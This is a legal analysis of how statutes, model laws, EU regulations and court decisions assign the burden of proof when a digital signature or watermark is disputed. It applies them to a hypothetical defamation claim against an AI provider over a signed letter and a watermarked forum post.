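The provider may claim that somebody else used its key to sign the PDF letter. Lawmakers have dealt with similar disputes since the 1990s, though they had orders, contracts and payments in mind. The signature passes the check, which shows that someone used a particular key, but the key's owner denies having used it. Legislators have disagreed about who then has to prove what.

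The starting point for these statutes was the older rule for handwritten signatures. Bohm, Brown and Gladman (2000) describe the English version in *Electronic Commerce*. If a person denies having signed a document, whoever wants to enforce it must prove that the person made or authorised the signature. A bank that pays a forged cheque must therefore refund its customer, however good the forgery and however carefully the bank checked it.

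Under this rule, a customer's unsupported denial will probably fail if the bank produces a signature that an expert cannot tell from the customer's, and it may fail even when the signature is a forgery. There is an exception when a customer knows that a relative has forged their signature on a cheque and does not protest. The customer then cannot reject the relative's next forgery, because the silence led the bank to trust the signature. A claimant might try a similar argument against a provider that discovered forgeries of its mark and told nobody, but she would have to show that the silence misled her.

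### Utah's presumption

Utah reversed the handwriting rule in 1995, when it passed the Digital Signature Act, the first American law of its kind. If a signature matched the public key in a valid certificate from a state-licensed certificate authority, a court had to presume that the person named in the certificate had made the signature and intended to sign. Someone whose key was stolen therefore had to bring evidence against the presumption.

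Bohm and his co-authors objected to this kind of rule in British and European proposals, but they do not discuss Utah. A bill then before the British Parliament would have let ministers treat the owner of a key as the signer until the owner proved otherwise. Bohm and his co-authors argued that ordinary people could not protect a key well enough to justify this presumption. People notice when a bank card is missing, but a virus can copy a key from a home computer and leave no evidence. Keeping the key on a smart card helps, but a dishonest payment terminal can display one transaction and have the card sign another.

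The three writers also argued that banks, which choose and pay for the security of electronic payments, have a reason to improve it if they carry the losses, while customers who carry the losses can do very little. They were willing to reconsider if banks supplied secure devices that outside experts had been free to examine. Australia had already considered the question, and its legislation kept the ordinary rule on the advice of a government expert group.

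Much of this reasoning favours Calder when applied to AI marks. The key's owner is a technology company that has its own security staff and chose the marking system, so it is far better placed than a home computer user to protect the key and find evidence of a theft. But forgers can imitate a company's watermark without the key, however well it is guarded. A presumption like Utah's would therefore be much easier to defend for the signed letter than for the forum post.

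Utah adopted a different law on electronic signatures in 2000 and repealed the Digital Signature Act in 2006. The critics may not have caused the repeal, because the state could by then rely on the newer law.

### Proof in any manner

The law Utah adopted in 2000 was the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a standard text for American states to enact. Every state except New York has adopted it, as has the District of Columbia, according to *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI* by the law firm Proskauer. Section 9 covers disputed signatures. In California's version, *Civil Code section 1633.9*, a signature belongs to a person "if it was the act of the person". The other side may show this in any manner, including by showing how well a security procedure, such as a password or a pair of keys, works.

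Section 9 contains no presumption, so a valid signature is one piece of evidence among others. The Act's drafters explained that the strength of a security procedure affects only how much weight the evidence deserves. They expected that a business might need evidence from its security procedure to answer a claim that a hacker had intervened, and that the other side could present evidence of forgery.

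A watermark is similar to the drafters' example of a fax. The line at the top of a fax identifies the machine that sent it. That line is not meant as a signature, but it can still help show where the fax came from. A watermark could likewise help show where an output came from, even if a court decided that it was not a signature. Both are less convincing as evidence if they are easy to fake.

A provider could not avoid section 9 by arguing that a computer, rather than the company, had signed the letter. If a business programs a computer to order goods when stocks run low, the order counts as the act of the business. Arizona made this explicit in *Attribution and effect of electronic record and signature*, which covers the acts of both a person and that person's "electronic agent". But section 9 leaves the effect of a signature to the context and to other law. A court could find that the provider's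 system signed the letter and still decide that the signature meant only "our software processed this file".

The Act applies only to transactions between parties who have agreed to deal with each other electronically. Calder has never dealt with the provider, so the Act would not directly govern her claim. A court would have to apply its ordinary rules of evidence, which also allow proof in many ways.

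### Agreed checks and duties of care

The United Nations commission on trade law drafted the 1996 Model Law on Electronic Commerce (UNCITRAL, 1999), which has no force in a country until that country enacts it. Under article 13, the recipient may treat a message as coming from the person named as its sender if it passed a checking procedure that person had agreed to beforehand, even if a thief sent it.

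The protection ends once the sender has warned the recipient and the recipient has had a reasonable time to react, but it still covers anything the recipient did earlier. UNCITRAL even accepted that a recipient might be able to rely on a message it knew to be false, so that businesses could depend on the procedures they had agreed. The recipient may also rely on a message from someone whose relationship with the sender gave them access to the sender's codes, unless reasonable care would have revealed that the message was not the sender's. Under a rule like this, a provider could not easily avoid responsibility by blaming a dishonest employee.

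Article 13 shows why the word "non-repudiation" causes confusion. Bohm and colleagues point out that engineers use it to mean a technical finding that the key's owner very probably made a signature, while lawyers may use it to mean a rule that binds the owner whether or not they made it. A legislature could attach such a rule to a poor watermark, or attach none to a watermark that is excellent evidence.

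A sender can choose a procedure alone and agree to be bound by whatever passes it. A provider that publishes a detector has hardly agreed to this if it warns, as Anthropic does, that a detected mark is not fully conclusive. UNCITRAL also states that this part of article 13 does not apply "in an open environment", where the parties have no previous agreement. An anonymous post on a local forum is made in such an environment.

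The commission returned to the subject in 2001 and gave each party duties. In the UN General Assembly's *Model Law on Electronic Signatures* (2002), anyone who neglects these duties bears the legal consequences:

- The signatory must take reasonable care to prevent others from using the key. If the signatory knows that someone has compromised the key, or knows of circumstances that create a substantial risk of this, they must promptly warn the people likely to rely on it (article 8).
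- The certifier, meaning the organisation that issues certificates, must take care that a certificate is accurate. It must also give people a way to find out whether the signatory controlled the key when it issued the certificate, and whether the key is still valid (article 9).
- The relying party must take reasonable steps to check the signature, including whether the certifier has revoked the certificate (article 11).

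Suppose a thief copied the provider's signing key in March, the provider found out in April, and the thief signed the letter about Calder in May. If the provider admitted the theft only when Calder sued, its claim of forgery would be true, but it could still be responsible under article 8 for failing to warn people. National law would determine the consequences of that failure. The duty to warn also depends on what the provider knew, so the provider would not breach it by failing to report a theft that nobody could have noticed.

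The hospital that received the letter might not have met the relying party's duty to take reasonable steps if it used a checking tool that ignores revoked certificates by default, as in the Nikon case. Calder could not run a comparable check on the forum post, because a statistical watermark has no certificate to revoke.

Article 6 sets a separate test for whether an electronic signature is reliable enough to satisfy a law that requires a signature. One condition is that only the signatory controlled the key at the time of signing. Someone who claims their key was stolen is disputing that condition, so the test does not settle who signed. Either side may also bring other evidence about the signature's reliability.

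The 2001 model law covers commercial activities, so it would not apply to a false accusation on a forum. But UNCITRAL (2001) describes the law's rules of conduct as possible guidelines for assessing duties and liabilities, and a court could use them to judge how a provider handled its keys.

### A rule to protect bank customers

Banks once used their contracts to move the risk of fraud to customers. *Who Carries the Risk of Fraud in Online and Internet Banking?*, by the British research body the Foundation for Information Policy Research, describes some of these terms. Customers with some accounts were liable unless they could prove the fraud, and in the worst case they were liable even with proof.

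If a customer denies having authorised a payment, Article 72 of the EU's second Payment Services Directive, from 2015, requires the bank to prove that it authenticated the payment, recorded it accurately and had no technical fault. The bank's record that someone used the customer's card or password is not necessarily enough to prove that the customer authorised the payment. If the bank accuses the customer of fraud or gross negligence, it must provide further evidence. EU negotiators agreed in November 2025 on a regulation to replace the directive's rules after a transition period.

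Article 72 applies only to payments, but a legislature might protect chatbot users with a similar rule. Suppose the watermark in the forum post contained an account number, and the provider used it to name a nurse at Calder's hospital as the author. Under such a rule, the provider would have to show that its marking system had worked properly. Even then, the match would not necessarily prove that the nurse had written the post.

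Calder is not the provider's customer, so the comparison fits her less well. But the reason for the rule still applies to her, because the provider, like a bank, runs the system and holds the records that could explain what happened.

### European signatures and timestamps

UNCITRAL calls a law "minimalist" if it gives every kind of electronic signature the same minimum legal status. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) No 910/2014* (2014), known as eIDAS, does this but also gives extra legal effects to signatures made with approved technology. A court may not reject a signature merely because it is electronic. A "qualified" signature, which needs a certified device and a certificate from a supervised issuer, has the same legal effect as a handwritten one.

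Article 25 gives a qualified electronic signature the same legal effect as a handwritten one, but it contains no presumption about who signed. So in a country that makes the relying party prove a disputed handwritten signature, that party would also have to prove a disputed qualified electronic signature, unless national law provides otherwise.

Section 371a of Germany's Code of Civil Procedure applies the rules on private paper documents to electronic documents with a qualified signature, according to the law firm Erdem & Erdem. DocuSign, which sells signing software, describes the effect as a rebuttable presumption about the signer's identity. To rebut it, the signer must present facts that raise serious doubt about whether they made the declaration.

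If this standard applied to Calder's letter, the provider could not defend itself by showing that researchers had forged other companies' marks. Records of a break-in during the week of the signing might be enough. But section 371a concerns signatures, which only a human being can make under eIDAS. A company's software makes what the regulation calls a seal.

EU law itself requires courts to presume, under article 41, that the date and time in a qualified timestamp are accurate and that nobody has changed the data since. If the newspaper in Calder's case obtained such a timestamp for its copy of the forum post on the day the post appeared, the court would presume that the copy existed in that form on that date. This would help if the provider later claimed that the watermark came from a key stolen the following month, though it would not show who wrote the post.

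### The qualified seal

An electronic seal is an organisation's equivalent of a personal signature. It shows which company or public body a document came from, and software can apply it without any employee reading the document. This makes it the closest existing legal model for a provider's mark. Under article 35 of eIDAS, a qualified seal carries a presumption that the data are intact and that their stated origin is correct. EU law gives a person's signature no such presumption of origin.

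A personal signature requires a key that the signer can use under their "sole control", while a seal only requires the organisation to have the key under its control. The looser rule suits a company whose servers may sign thousands of files an hour. It also means that nobody can tell from a seal which employee or customer was responsible for a document.

To get the presumption, a provider would have to meet these conditions:

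- A qualified issuer supplies the certificate. An accredited body audits the issuer at least every 24 months, and a national supervisory body can order further audits or withdraw its status. The issuer may start work only after its name appears on a national trusted list.
- The issuer verifies the provider's identity, for example by meeting an authorised representative, and names the provider in the certificate.
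- A certified device protects the key against copying and against use by others. The certification lasts for at most five years, and the device needs a check for vulnerabilities every two years.
- The seal has a unique link to the provider and can identify it, and anyone who checks the seal can detect a later change to the data.
- If the issuer revokes the certificate, it publishes this within 24 hours of receiving the request. Anyone can look up the certificate's status free of charge.

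The issuer must also report serious security breaches to the supervisory body within 24 hours and keep records for use in court. These duties matter because an outside organisation has checked some of the facts Calder could not check herself.

The kind of text watermark that Google and Anthropic use could not meet the fourth condition, because it tolerates small edits. The European Union made the regulation technology-neutral, so any method that meets the requirements, including a watermark, can have the same legal effects. A cryptographic text watermark that fails after any change might come closer, but its provider would still need the certificate and the device.

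The signed PDF letter is much closer to a qualified seal because it already has a certificate and a signature that reveals any change. But C2PA chooses the authorities on its Trust List, while EU countries keep the lists of qualified issuers, so a "trusted" result from a C2PA checking tool does not mean that the file has a qualified seal. An issuer outside the EU counts as equivalent only if the EU has recognised it through a formal act or an international agreement.

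No major AI provider appears to have announced a qualified seal for its models' outputs. Calder's expert could check whether a particular file has one. The certificate must state in machine-readable form that it is a qualified certificate for a seal, its issuer must be on the national list, and a certified device must have created the seal. If the file failed any of these checks, the court could still consider the signature as evidence, but it would not have to presume anything about the letter's origin.

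### What the seal's presumption would cover

Even a qualified seal would cover only the first two links in Calder's chain, that the mark is present and that it belongs to the provider. It would also protect against the argument that somebody altered the file later. If the provider claimed that a thief used its key, it would have to bring evidence against the presumed origin. Article 35 does not specify how much evidence is enough, so that would depend on national law.

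The meaning of "origin" is harder to settle for a chatbot's output. The European Union intended seals to show that a document "was issued by a legal person". A bank that seals an account statement has clearly issued it. If a user types an accusation and asks a chatbot to turn it into a PDF, the provider can reasonably argue that it sealed a record of its software's work and did not issue the accusation. A manifest that described the file as converted would support this argument.

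The presumption could also apply to a file that the provider's software should never have sealed. Certification covers the hardware and system software that protect the key, but the regulation's recitals exclude the application that selects what to sign. Bohm and colleagues had criticised the same gap in the EU's earlier signature directive, because a secure device could sign a document that its owner had never seen. Nikon's camera had a similar fault. A provider with a qualified seal could therefore need to show that its signing application had failed, even if its key was fully protected.

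Revocation would not always help the provider either. A revoked certificate is invalid from the moment of revocation, but seals made before then can still pass the check. If a thief used the key to seal a letter on Monday and the issuer revoked the certificate on Thursday, the letter would still appear valid, and the provider would have to prove the theft. A reliable timestamp would at least stop the thief from making a new letter on Friday and dating it Monday.

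If the certificate issuer caused the problem, for example by giving an impostor a certificate in the provider's name, Calder might have a claim against the issuer. Under article 13 of the European Union's regulation, issuers are liable for damage they cause intentionally or negligently by breaking its rules. A qualified issuer has to prove that it was not at fault, but with any other issuer the injured person has to prove fault. Issuers can limit their liability by announcing restrictions on how people may use their certificates, as long as outsiders can recognise those restrictions.

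This liability rule is separate from the presumption of origin and would probably not apply to an AI company that only seals its own outputs. Article 13 covers businesses that provide trust services, such as issuing certificates or creating seals for others, and the AI company would normally be a customer of such a business. Calder could use the seal to connect the letter with the company, but she would still need defamation law or some other rule to make the company pay.

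A provider that expects to be sued has little reason to buy a qualified seal for this purpose, since the presumption would mostly help the people suing it. Using seals might help it disown a fake letter that lacked one, but only if it could show that it sealed all its genuine letters and that nobody had stripped the seal from this one. The regulation does not oblige anyone to use a seal. Unless another law required AI companies to do so, the strongest presumption of origin in EU signature law would apply only if the company that might later want to deny the document had chosen to seal it.

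## Court decisions on disputed signatures, bank cards and traced copies

American judges regularly decide whether someone made an electronic signature, often because of an arbitration agreement. For example, an employee sues over a dismissal or unpaid wages. The employer produces an electronic form, apparently signed by the employee, agreeing to take such disputes to a private arbitrator instead of a court. The employee denies having signed it, and the judge has to decide whether they did before anyone can consider the dismissal or wage claim.

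The statutes let the employer prove the signature in any manner, so these rulings show what judges have found convincing. Like Calder, the employer relies on a mark that the other side disowns. But the employer also runs the system that produced the mark and can send its own staff to explain it, which Calder can't do. None of these decisions concerns an AI watermark or a Content Credential, so they apply to her case only by analogy.

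### What the relying side had to explain

Much of the California case law goes back to *Ruiz v. Moss Bros. Auto Group*, which an appeal court decided in December 2014. Ernesto Ruiz, a service technician, had sued over unpaid overtime and missed breaks. The company produced an arbitration agreement from 2011 with Ruiz's printed name, a date and a time. Ruiz did not recall signing it. He said he would not have signed such a waiver, according to Midpage's case summary, *Ruiz v. Moss Bros. Auto*.

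Mary Main, the company's business manager, declared that Ruiz had signed. After he disputed this, Main added that every employee logged in to the personnel system with a unique ID and password to review and sign the form. The court still refused to order arbitration, because the name on the form and Main's belief were not enough to show that Ruiz had signed. She had not said that only a person using Ruiz's login could have put his name on the agreement, or that the time printed on it was the time of signing.

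Another employer supplied the missing explanation about a month later. Jay Espejo, a doctor, alleged that a medical group had dismissed him for reporting a colleague's prescribing. The group had asked for arbitration four days before the *Ruiz* decision, and after the decision its systems consultant, Julie Tellez, filed a second, much more detailed declaration. She explained that the group had given Espejo a username and password by telephone, and that he had to replace the password before he could open any document. The software put whatever name he typed on the signature line, with the date, time and internet address.

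Espejo remembered signing his employment contract but not the arbitration procedure. His name was entered on the contract at 3:15 p.m. and on the procedure at 3:16, both from the same internet address. He said he had typed his name only once and would not have signed the eight-page procedure without reading it.

In *Espejo v. Southern California Permanente Medical Group* (2016), the trial judge excluded Tellez's second declaration because it was late. The California Court of Appeal reversed that decision. It held that an employer can begin by attaching a copy of the signed agreement and has to prove that the signature is genuine only after the employee challenges it. Tellez's account then met the usual civil standard of more likely than not.

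Tellez had shown only that somebody using Espejo's username and password had signed. The court accepted the inference that the doctor himself had done so, and nothing in the judgment suggests that anyone else knew the new password. The court also rejected Espejo's suggestion that the software had copied his name from the contract onto the second document, because this contradicted Tellez's description of the process. But the ruling did not send Espejo to arbitration, since the trial judge still had to decide whether the agreement was unfair.

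Renovate America had to explain a disputed signature even though it carried the mark of a well-known signing company. Rosa Fabian said the company had arranged financing for her solar panels entirely by telephone and had never given her a document to sign. The company produced a contract with her printed name, the words "DocuSigned by", a 15-character code and the message "ID Verification Complete". Its compliance director declared that she had "entered into" the contract.

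In *Fabian v. Renovate America, Inc* (2019), the California Court of Appeal upheld a trial judge's finding that Renovate had not proved Fabian signed the contract. The trial judge had given both sides extra time to gather evidence, but nobody explained who sent Fabian the contract, how her name got onto it, what the code meant or how anyone had verified her identity. Renovate cited an earlier case in which a court had accepted a DocuSign signature, but the company in the earlier case had described the signing process. Renovate also complained that Fabian had not explained how her signature came to be there, but the court left the burden of proof with Renovate.

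Calder could lose in the same way if she gave the judge only a screenshot reading "mark detected" or "trusted". These messages mean little until a witness explains what the software checked and who could have produced the result. For the PDF letter, an independent expert could explain the signature and the certificate from public documents, but not who at the provider had access to the signing service in the week of the letter.

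Authenticating an electronic signature does not require certainty. The California Court of Appeal repeated a remark from *Ruiz* that the burden "is not great". Renovate lost because it left out facts that a company running an electronic signature system would normally know.

### When other people had the same access

Maureen Bannister had worked in the office of a nursing facility for 30 years when Marinidence bought it. She lost her job a year later and sued for discrimination, retaliation and defamation, as Seyfarth's *If The Signing’s Not Real, Don’t Count On Appeal* (2021) describes. Marinidence relied on an arbitration agreement that she had apparently signed electronically with her new employee paperwork.

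According to the law firm Liebert Cassidy Whitmore, however, Bannister told the court that a manager named Matson had completed that paperwork for her and other employees without mentioning arbitration or asking them to click "I agree". She also produced emails showing that Matson kept completing employees' forms remotely after leaving the facility.

The access controls did not rule this out, because every employee had the same PIN. The trial judge concluded that Marinidence had not shown that Bannister herself signed, and the appeal court agreed. Liebert Cassidy Whitmore explains that the company had not rebutted evidence that other people could complete the form and that the manager had done so for others.

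Bannister's case differs from Espejo's partly because Espejo had chosen his own password, while Bannister's employer relied on a PIN that many people knew. Bannister also named the person who might have signed for her and had emails to support her account. The emails made a false signature a realistic explanation for this form, where the shared PIN alone would have shown only that one was possible.

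A provider that gives each customer a separate watermark key could run into the same difficulty, because it can use any of the keys itself. If it named the nurse at Calder's hospital as the author of the forum post, the nurse could answer that one of the provider's employees, or anyone who had taken over the account, could have produced the same mark. Under the reasoning in *Bannister*, the provider would have a much stronger case with records of who logged in and what they asked for than with the key alone.

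The form of the disputed mark can also raise doubts. In *Garcia v. Stoneledge Furniture*, a 2024 California appeal, the employer failed to prove that the signature on an arbitration agreement was Garcia's. Bhargava and Bennett note in *E-Signature Best Practices For Employers After Calif. Ruling* that five other onboarding documents had an internet address under the signature and required Garcia to enter a password. The arbitration agreement had no address and no sign that she had used the password.

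Calder's expert could make a similar comparison with files the provider signed in the same week. If all of those have a timestamp from an outside authority and the letter about Calder doesn't, the letter was signed in an unusual way, which would support the provider's claim of forgery. If the letter matches the others in every detail, the provider loses one possible argument, although a thief with full access to the signing service could produce a file that looks just as normal.

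California judges disagree about how much a denial has to contain. In *Iyere v. Wise Auto Group* (2023), the employees had signed on paper, and each said, "I do not know how my signature was placed" on the documents. The California Court of Appeal held that this was not enough to put the signatures in dispute. People can tell whether handwriting is theirs, but they can't tell from a name in a computer's typeface whether they signed. Someone who doesn't remember signing electronically may therefore be unable to say more than that.

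In an earlier decision, *Gamboa v. Northeast Community Clinic*, the court had said there was no legal difference between electronic and physical signatures. Watson, in *California Court of Appeal Calls Into Question Evidentiary Value of Electronic Signatures*, suggested that businesses consider returning to physical signatures until the courts resolved the question. The California Supreme Court has not yet given conclusive guidance, according to the National Law Review.

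An AI company can't recognise its model's writing by eye either, but it may be able to search its logs. A statement that the company has "no record" of the post about Calder is good evidence for the defence if the company stores every output for a year and somebody searches properly, but it is almost no evidence if the company deletes conversations after 30 days.

### Bare denials against a secure system

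The strongest ruling for a party relying on an electronic mark comes from Texas. Aerotek, a staffing company, hired four workers for a construction project through an online application. All four lost their jobs soon afterwards and sued for racial discrimination and retaliation. They agreed they had completed the application but swore they had never seen the arbitration agreement it included.

Aerotek's program manager, Phaedra Marsh, explained the system to the trial judge and demonstrated it on a laptop. Each candidate chose a user ID, a password and security questions that Aerotek did not know. The software recorded and timestamped nearly every action. Candidates could not submit the application without signing every required document, and Aerotek could not change the documents afterwards. The records showed that the four workers had signed the arbitration agreement between 9 and 30 minutes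 after the first form.

The trial judge believed the workers. A divided appeal court upheld the decision, partly because Marsh was not an IT expert and Aerotek had called no witness from the company that wrote the software. The majority also thought the demonstration showed only how the system worked that day.

In *Aerotek, Inc. v. Boyd*, the Texas Supreme Court reversed in May 2021, with one judge dissenting. Chief Justice Hecht wrote that a record can be attributed to the one person who holds the unique, secret credentials needed to create or change it. Once Aerotek had proved how its security worked, the workers' "mere denials" were not enough, and they had to show how their signatures could have got onto the agreements without their involvement.

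Hecht answered the objections about Marsh by noting that Marsh had helped design the system, managed its use in hundreds of thousands of hirings, and testified that the process had not changed. The workers could have asked for Aerotek's records or had an expert test the software, but they did neither. Hecht denied that the ruling made electronic signatures impossible to challenge, because the workers could have challenged theirs with evidence but had relied on argument.

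One worker's case was closer to Bannister's. Jimmy Allen said he was not good with computers and that an assistant, Sybil Harper, had signed all his paperwork electronically while he sat with her. Harper did not remember him, but she had helped more than a hundred candidates in the same way. She testified that she asked for consent at each step and had never attached a signature without it. Hecht found this evidence sufficient because Allen didn't claim she had departed from her routine, but Bannister had produced emails about what the manager actually did.

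In *Aerotek, Inc. v. Boyd*, the dissenting judge, Jeffrey Boyd, who shares a surname with one of the workers, called Aerotek's evidence "quite compelling" but would still have left the trial judge's decision in place. He pointed out that skipping the agreement was impossible only if Marsh was right about the software, and the workers' sworn statements contradicted her. Some of the testimony had to be false, and it was the trial judge's job to decide which.

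Boyd compared the workers with Mary Weaver, whose case reached the Texas courts ninety years earlier. A recorded deed appeared to carry her signature, and a notary swore to having watched her sign it at home. She swore that the notary had never been in her house, and the courts let the jury believe her. Boyd added that technology has made it easier both to sign contracts and to manufacture false evidence of them.

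The majority's word "mere" is somewhat unfair to people who are telling the truth, because someone who never saw a document can't say much more about it than that. But if a sworn denial were always enough to keep a signature in dispute, even a very well-designed signing system would give little protection against a person who regretted signing. Hecht's answer depends on the person who denies the signature having a fair chance to examine the system. These workers had that chance and did not use it.

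A California appeal court might well have upheld the trial judge's ruling on the same evidence. In *Fabian*, the California Court of Appeal said that a party with the burden of proof finds it "almost impossible" to win an appeal after the trial judge finds its evidence too weak. Espejo's employer avoided this difficulty because the trial judge had excluded its main evidence without weighing it. A lawyer comparing these cases should therefore ask who decided the facts, because evidence that failed to convince one judge could still convince another.

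If a Texas court applied Hecht's reasoning to the letter about Calder, the provider would be in the workers' position. Calder would have to prove that only someone with the provider's private key could have made the signature and that the provider protected the key and the signing software well. The provider would then need more than a denial, such as evidence of a break-in or a software fault.

This reasoning doesn't apply to the forum post. Hecht could attribute the record to the person because nobody could create it without the secret credentials. In the forgery experiments, outsiders imitated some watermarks without the secret key. Calder would first have to show that this provider's text watermark couldn't be imitated without the key, and no published test has shown that.

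### Bank cards and the testimony of a machine

Bank customers disputed computer records well before employees did. In *Judd v. Citibank*, a New York civil court considered two cash withdrawals from early 1980 totaling $800. Dorothy Judd said she had been at work both times, produced a letter from her employer confirming this, and denied giving anyone her card or code. The bank submitted computer printouts and a description of its security, under which a withdrawal required both the card and the code.

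The judge saw this as a choice between believing a person and believing a machine, and chose the person. The ruling allowed a credible witness to overcome the machine's record. Judd's denial was also specific. She told the court where she had been at the times on the printout, and someone else confirmed it.

An English bank won a similar dispute in 2009. Alain Job sued Halifax in Nottingham over £2,100 of cash machine withdrawals that he said he had not made. According to the bank's logs, the machines had read a card's chip and received the correct PIN. Copying a card's magnetic stripe was a familiar fraud by then, but the chip was much harder to copy. The county court judge thought it more likely that somebody had used the genuine card than that a thief had cloned the chip.

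The log was useful in *Job* because it helped to distinguish the genuine card from a copy, whereas an ordinary watermark detector can't tell a genuine mark from a successful forgery.

Neither ruling binds other courts, and the amounts were small. Germany's highest civil court, the Bundesgerichtshof, has developed the law on this question much further through a rule of evidence called *Anscheinsbeweis*, or prima facie proof. If an event usually has a particular cause, a court may infer that cause without direct evidence. The other side can defeat the inference by proving facts that make an unusual cause a serious possibility, even if it can't prove what actually happened.

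In 2004, the court applied this rule to a woman whose bank card a thief had stolen and used with the correct PIN. Under her contract, the savings bank bore any losses from before she reported the theft, unless she had been grossly negligent (Bundesgerichtshof, 2004). Writing the PIN on the card or keeping the two together counted as gross negligence. The court inferred that she had done something of this kind, so she had to bear the loss.

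According to von Engelhardt's *Bank Customers responsible for Lost EC-Card*, the court based this inference on its view that the card system was adequately secure against misuse, so a customer could win only with circumstantial evidence of misuse or a security failure. If nobody could realistically work out the PIN from the card, either the customer had withdrawn the money or the thief had found the PIN with the card.

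BVR's *Tätigkeitsbericht 2019* (2019), a report on complaints against Germany's cooperative banks, shows that the ombudsman decided for customers who rebutted the inference, drawn from use of the correct PIN, that they had been careless with their card. The report also cites a 2011 ruling in which the Bundesgerichtshof limited this inference to withdrawals made with the original card, so it does not apply if a criminal may have used a copy.

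That limit is useful for judging the forum post. A court that inferred the provider's involvement from a watermark would be treating the mark as if it came from the original card. If forgers can make a passable copy without the provider's key, the usual explanation for a positive result may still be that the model wrote the text, but the court would need evidence of how rare successful copies are, and nobody has a reliable figure. A valid signature on the signed letter is much more like the use of the original card.

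Schmid, in *CyLaw-Report V*, considered the 2004 ruling interesting for internet law because cashless payment is important in online commerce and government. Hoeren and Kairies (2015), in *Der Anscheinsbeweis im Bankenbereich*, examined whether the reasoning about cards could also apply to online banking.

The Bundesgerichtshof considered that question in January 2016. A company's managing director could approve transfers from its account with a PIN and a one-time code that the bank sent by text message. Somebody used both to transfer €235,000 to a third party. The bank sued the company for the money, and the company denied authorising the transfer. It said the managing director normally had the phone that received the codes.

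The lower courts had applied the inference in the bank's favour. The Bundesgerichtshof accepted that a court could do so in online banking, but only after finding that the security procedure was practically impossible to overcome at the time of the transfer and that the bank had used it properly and without errors on that occasion. The lower court had not made these findings, so the case went back for another hearing.

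Even after a bank proved all of that, the customer could use other facts to cast doubt on the inference and did not have to identify the exact method of attack. The court also refused to infer gross negligence merely because somebody had misused an online account with the correct codes. There are more ways to steal a code from a phone or computer than to learn the PIN of a stolen card, so the misuse isn't clear evidence of one kind of carelessness.

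This ruling separates the question of whether the marking system was generally secure when the disputed text appeared from the question of whether it worked properly that day. People often merge the two when they discuss watermarks. A provider could have an excellent signing system but release a faulty update, as Nikon did for its camera. It could also have a text watermark that ran as designed but was easy to copy. Calder would need satisfactory answers to both questions before a German court could apply the inference against the provider.

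If researchers first published a forgery of a watermark in November, a court can't assume that the watermark was secure in August, since someone else may have found the method earlier. The November forgery also doesn't prove that anyone could have forged the watermark in August. An expert would have to consider how difficult the attack was and whether the provider had changed its system between those dates.

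### A marked film and an absent defendant

*Warner Bros. v. Caridi* (2004) involved a watermark that identified the recipient of a film copy rather than an AI model. Film studios used to send promotional copies, known as screeners, to Academy Awards voters. Carmine Caridi, an actor and Academy member, had promised in writing not to pass his on. Hidden marks in illegal copies of *The Last Samurai* and *Mystic River* linked them to the screeners Warner Bros. had sent him.

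The studio sued Caridi and Russell Sprague of Illinois, alleging that Caridi had been sending his screeners to Sprague, who copied them. Caridi did not defend the case, so the federal court in Los Angeles took the studio's factual allegations as true and ordered him to pay $300,000 in damages for the two films, plus legal costs.

Nobody in *Caridi* argued that the marks were forged, so the judge did not have to hear about error rates, test the watermark or ask who else could have made a copy with Caridi's number. The case shows how a watermark can help a company find someone to sue, but it gives almost no guidance on what a court should do if that person says the mark is false.

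A defendant who contested such a case could have argued that the seller may have leaked the copy, which is an old objection to fingerprinting. A burglar or a houseguest could also have copied the tape. Even a perfect mark would have identified only the copy and the person the studio sent it to, so the claim that Caridi then gave it to Sprague needed other evidence.

An account number in an AI watermark likewise doesn't prove who used the account or published the output. Even if the provider proved that the nurse was using the account, it would still have to show that the nurse published the accusation or meant somebody else to publish it. If the nurse didn't answer the lawsuit, the court might never examine these questions.

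### When the side that denies the mark holds the records

In every contested case above, the party relying on the electronic record also ran the system. Employers explained their own hiring software, and banks produced their own logs. When the explanation was poor, the judge could fairly hold that against the party relying on the record. But in Calder's lawsuit against the provider, she relies on the mark, while the provider denies the mark and has nearly all the information about how it works.

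A strict application of *Ruiz* and *Fabian* could therefore be harsh on her. She can't describe the provider's access controls any better than Ruiz could have described his employer's personnel system. But in an American lawsuit, she can ask for documents and question the provider's employees under oath before trial. Hecht criticised the Aerotek workers for not using these powers, and her lawyer should expect a court to want her to use them.

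She should request the kinds of evidence that were missing in the earlier cases. For the PDF letter, she should ask who could use the signing service, how the software decided what to sign, and whether its log contains an entry for this file. For the forum post, she needs the detector's score and settings, the number of keys, any stored output that resembles the text, and any internal test of whether outsiders could forge the mark. If the company tested forgery and found it easy, the result would hurt her case, but she would be better off learning that before trial.

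The provider should have to make its denial equally specific. Judd named a place, and Bannister named a manager and produced emails. A provider that says only that "watermarks can be forged" gives the judge no fact about the post. The provider could name the forgery method it suspects, estimate what a forger would have needed, and search its logs and show the results. If it blames a stolen key, it could say which key and when it learned of the theft.

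A court shouldn't require the provider to identify the forger. The workers in *Aerotek* had to show how their signatures could have appeared without them, but the German court let a bank customer defeat the inference without proving a particular attack. The German rule seems better here because a successful forger may leave no trace on the provider's systems. The judge can still give little weight to a possible method of forgery if it required a million queries and the accusation appeared in a small local forum within an hour of the event it described.

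Access by other people could help either side in this dispute. In *Bannister*, the manager's access weakened the employer's case because the employer had to prove that one particular person signed. Calder instead needs to connect the letter with the provider. If an employee of the provider signed it without permission, that would rule out an outside thief, and the question would become whether the provider is responsible for its employee. Evidence that hundreds of contractors could use the key would help the provider suggest a theft, but it would also show that the provider had protected its key badly.

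## How standards bodies deal with repudiation and stolen keys

If the provider claims that a thief signed the PDF letter about Calder, three dates will matter: when the thief got the key, when the provider found out, and when the letter was signed. Engineers have been writing rules for such disputes since the 1990s. Some hoped to build signatures that nobody could deny, but under the current standards a signature provides only evidence that a judge can weigh.

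### The retreat from "non-repudiation"

Engineers called the original goal non-repudiation. ISO/IEC's *Information security — Non-repudiation* (2020), the main international standard on the subject, defines a non-repudiation service as one that generates, stores and verifies evidence about an event for use in a later dispute. The standard does not cover deciding the dispute. It also treats each kind of event separately, so evidence that somebody sent a message is not evidence that it arrived.

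Web browsers and Content Credentials both use the certificate standard X.509. An X.509 certificate has nine yes-or-no flags that show what its key may be used for, and one of them was called "nonRepudiation". *PKIX Certificate and CRL Profile* (Cooper et al., 2008), the internet's version of the standard, describes this flag as marking keys for a service that protects against "the signing entity falsely denying some action".

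But an issuer sets the flag when it issues the certificate, which may be a year before the disputed signature, so the flag can't show who used the key at a particular time. In *The Great nonRepudiation vs. digitalSignature Debate*, on a mailing list for email security, Aram (2002) advised people never to set the flag because it "doesn't mean anything". Lecture slides from the University of Auckland describe two competing interpretations of the flag, with technical rulebooks split about evenly between them.

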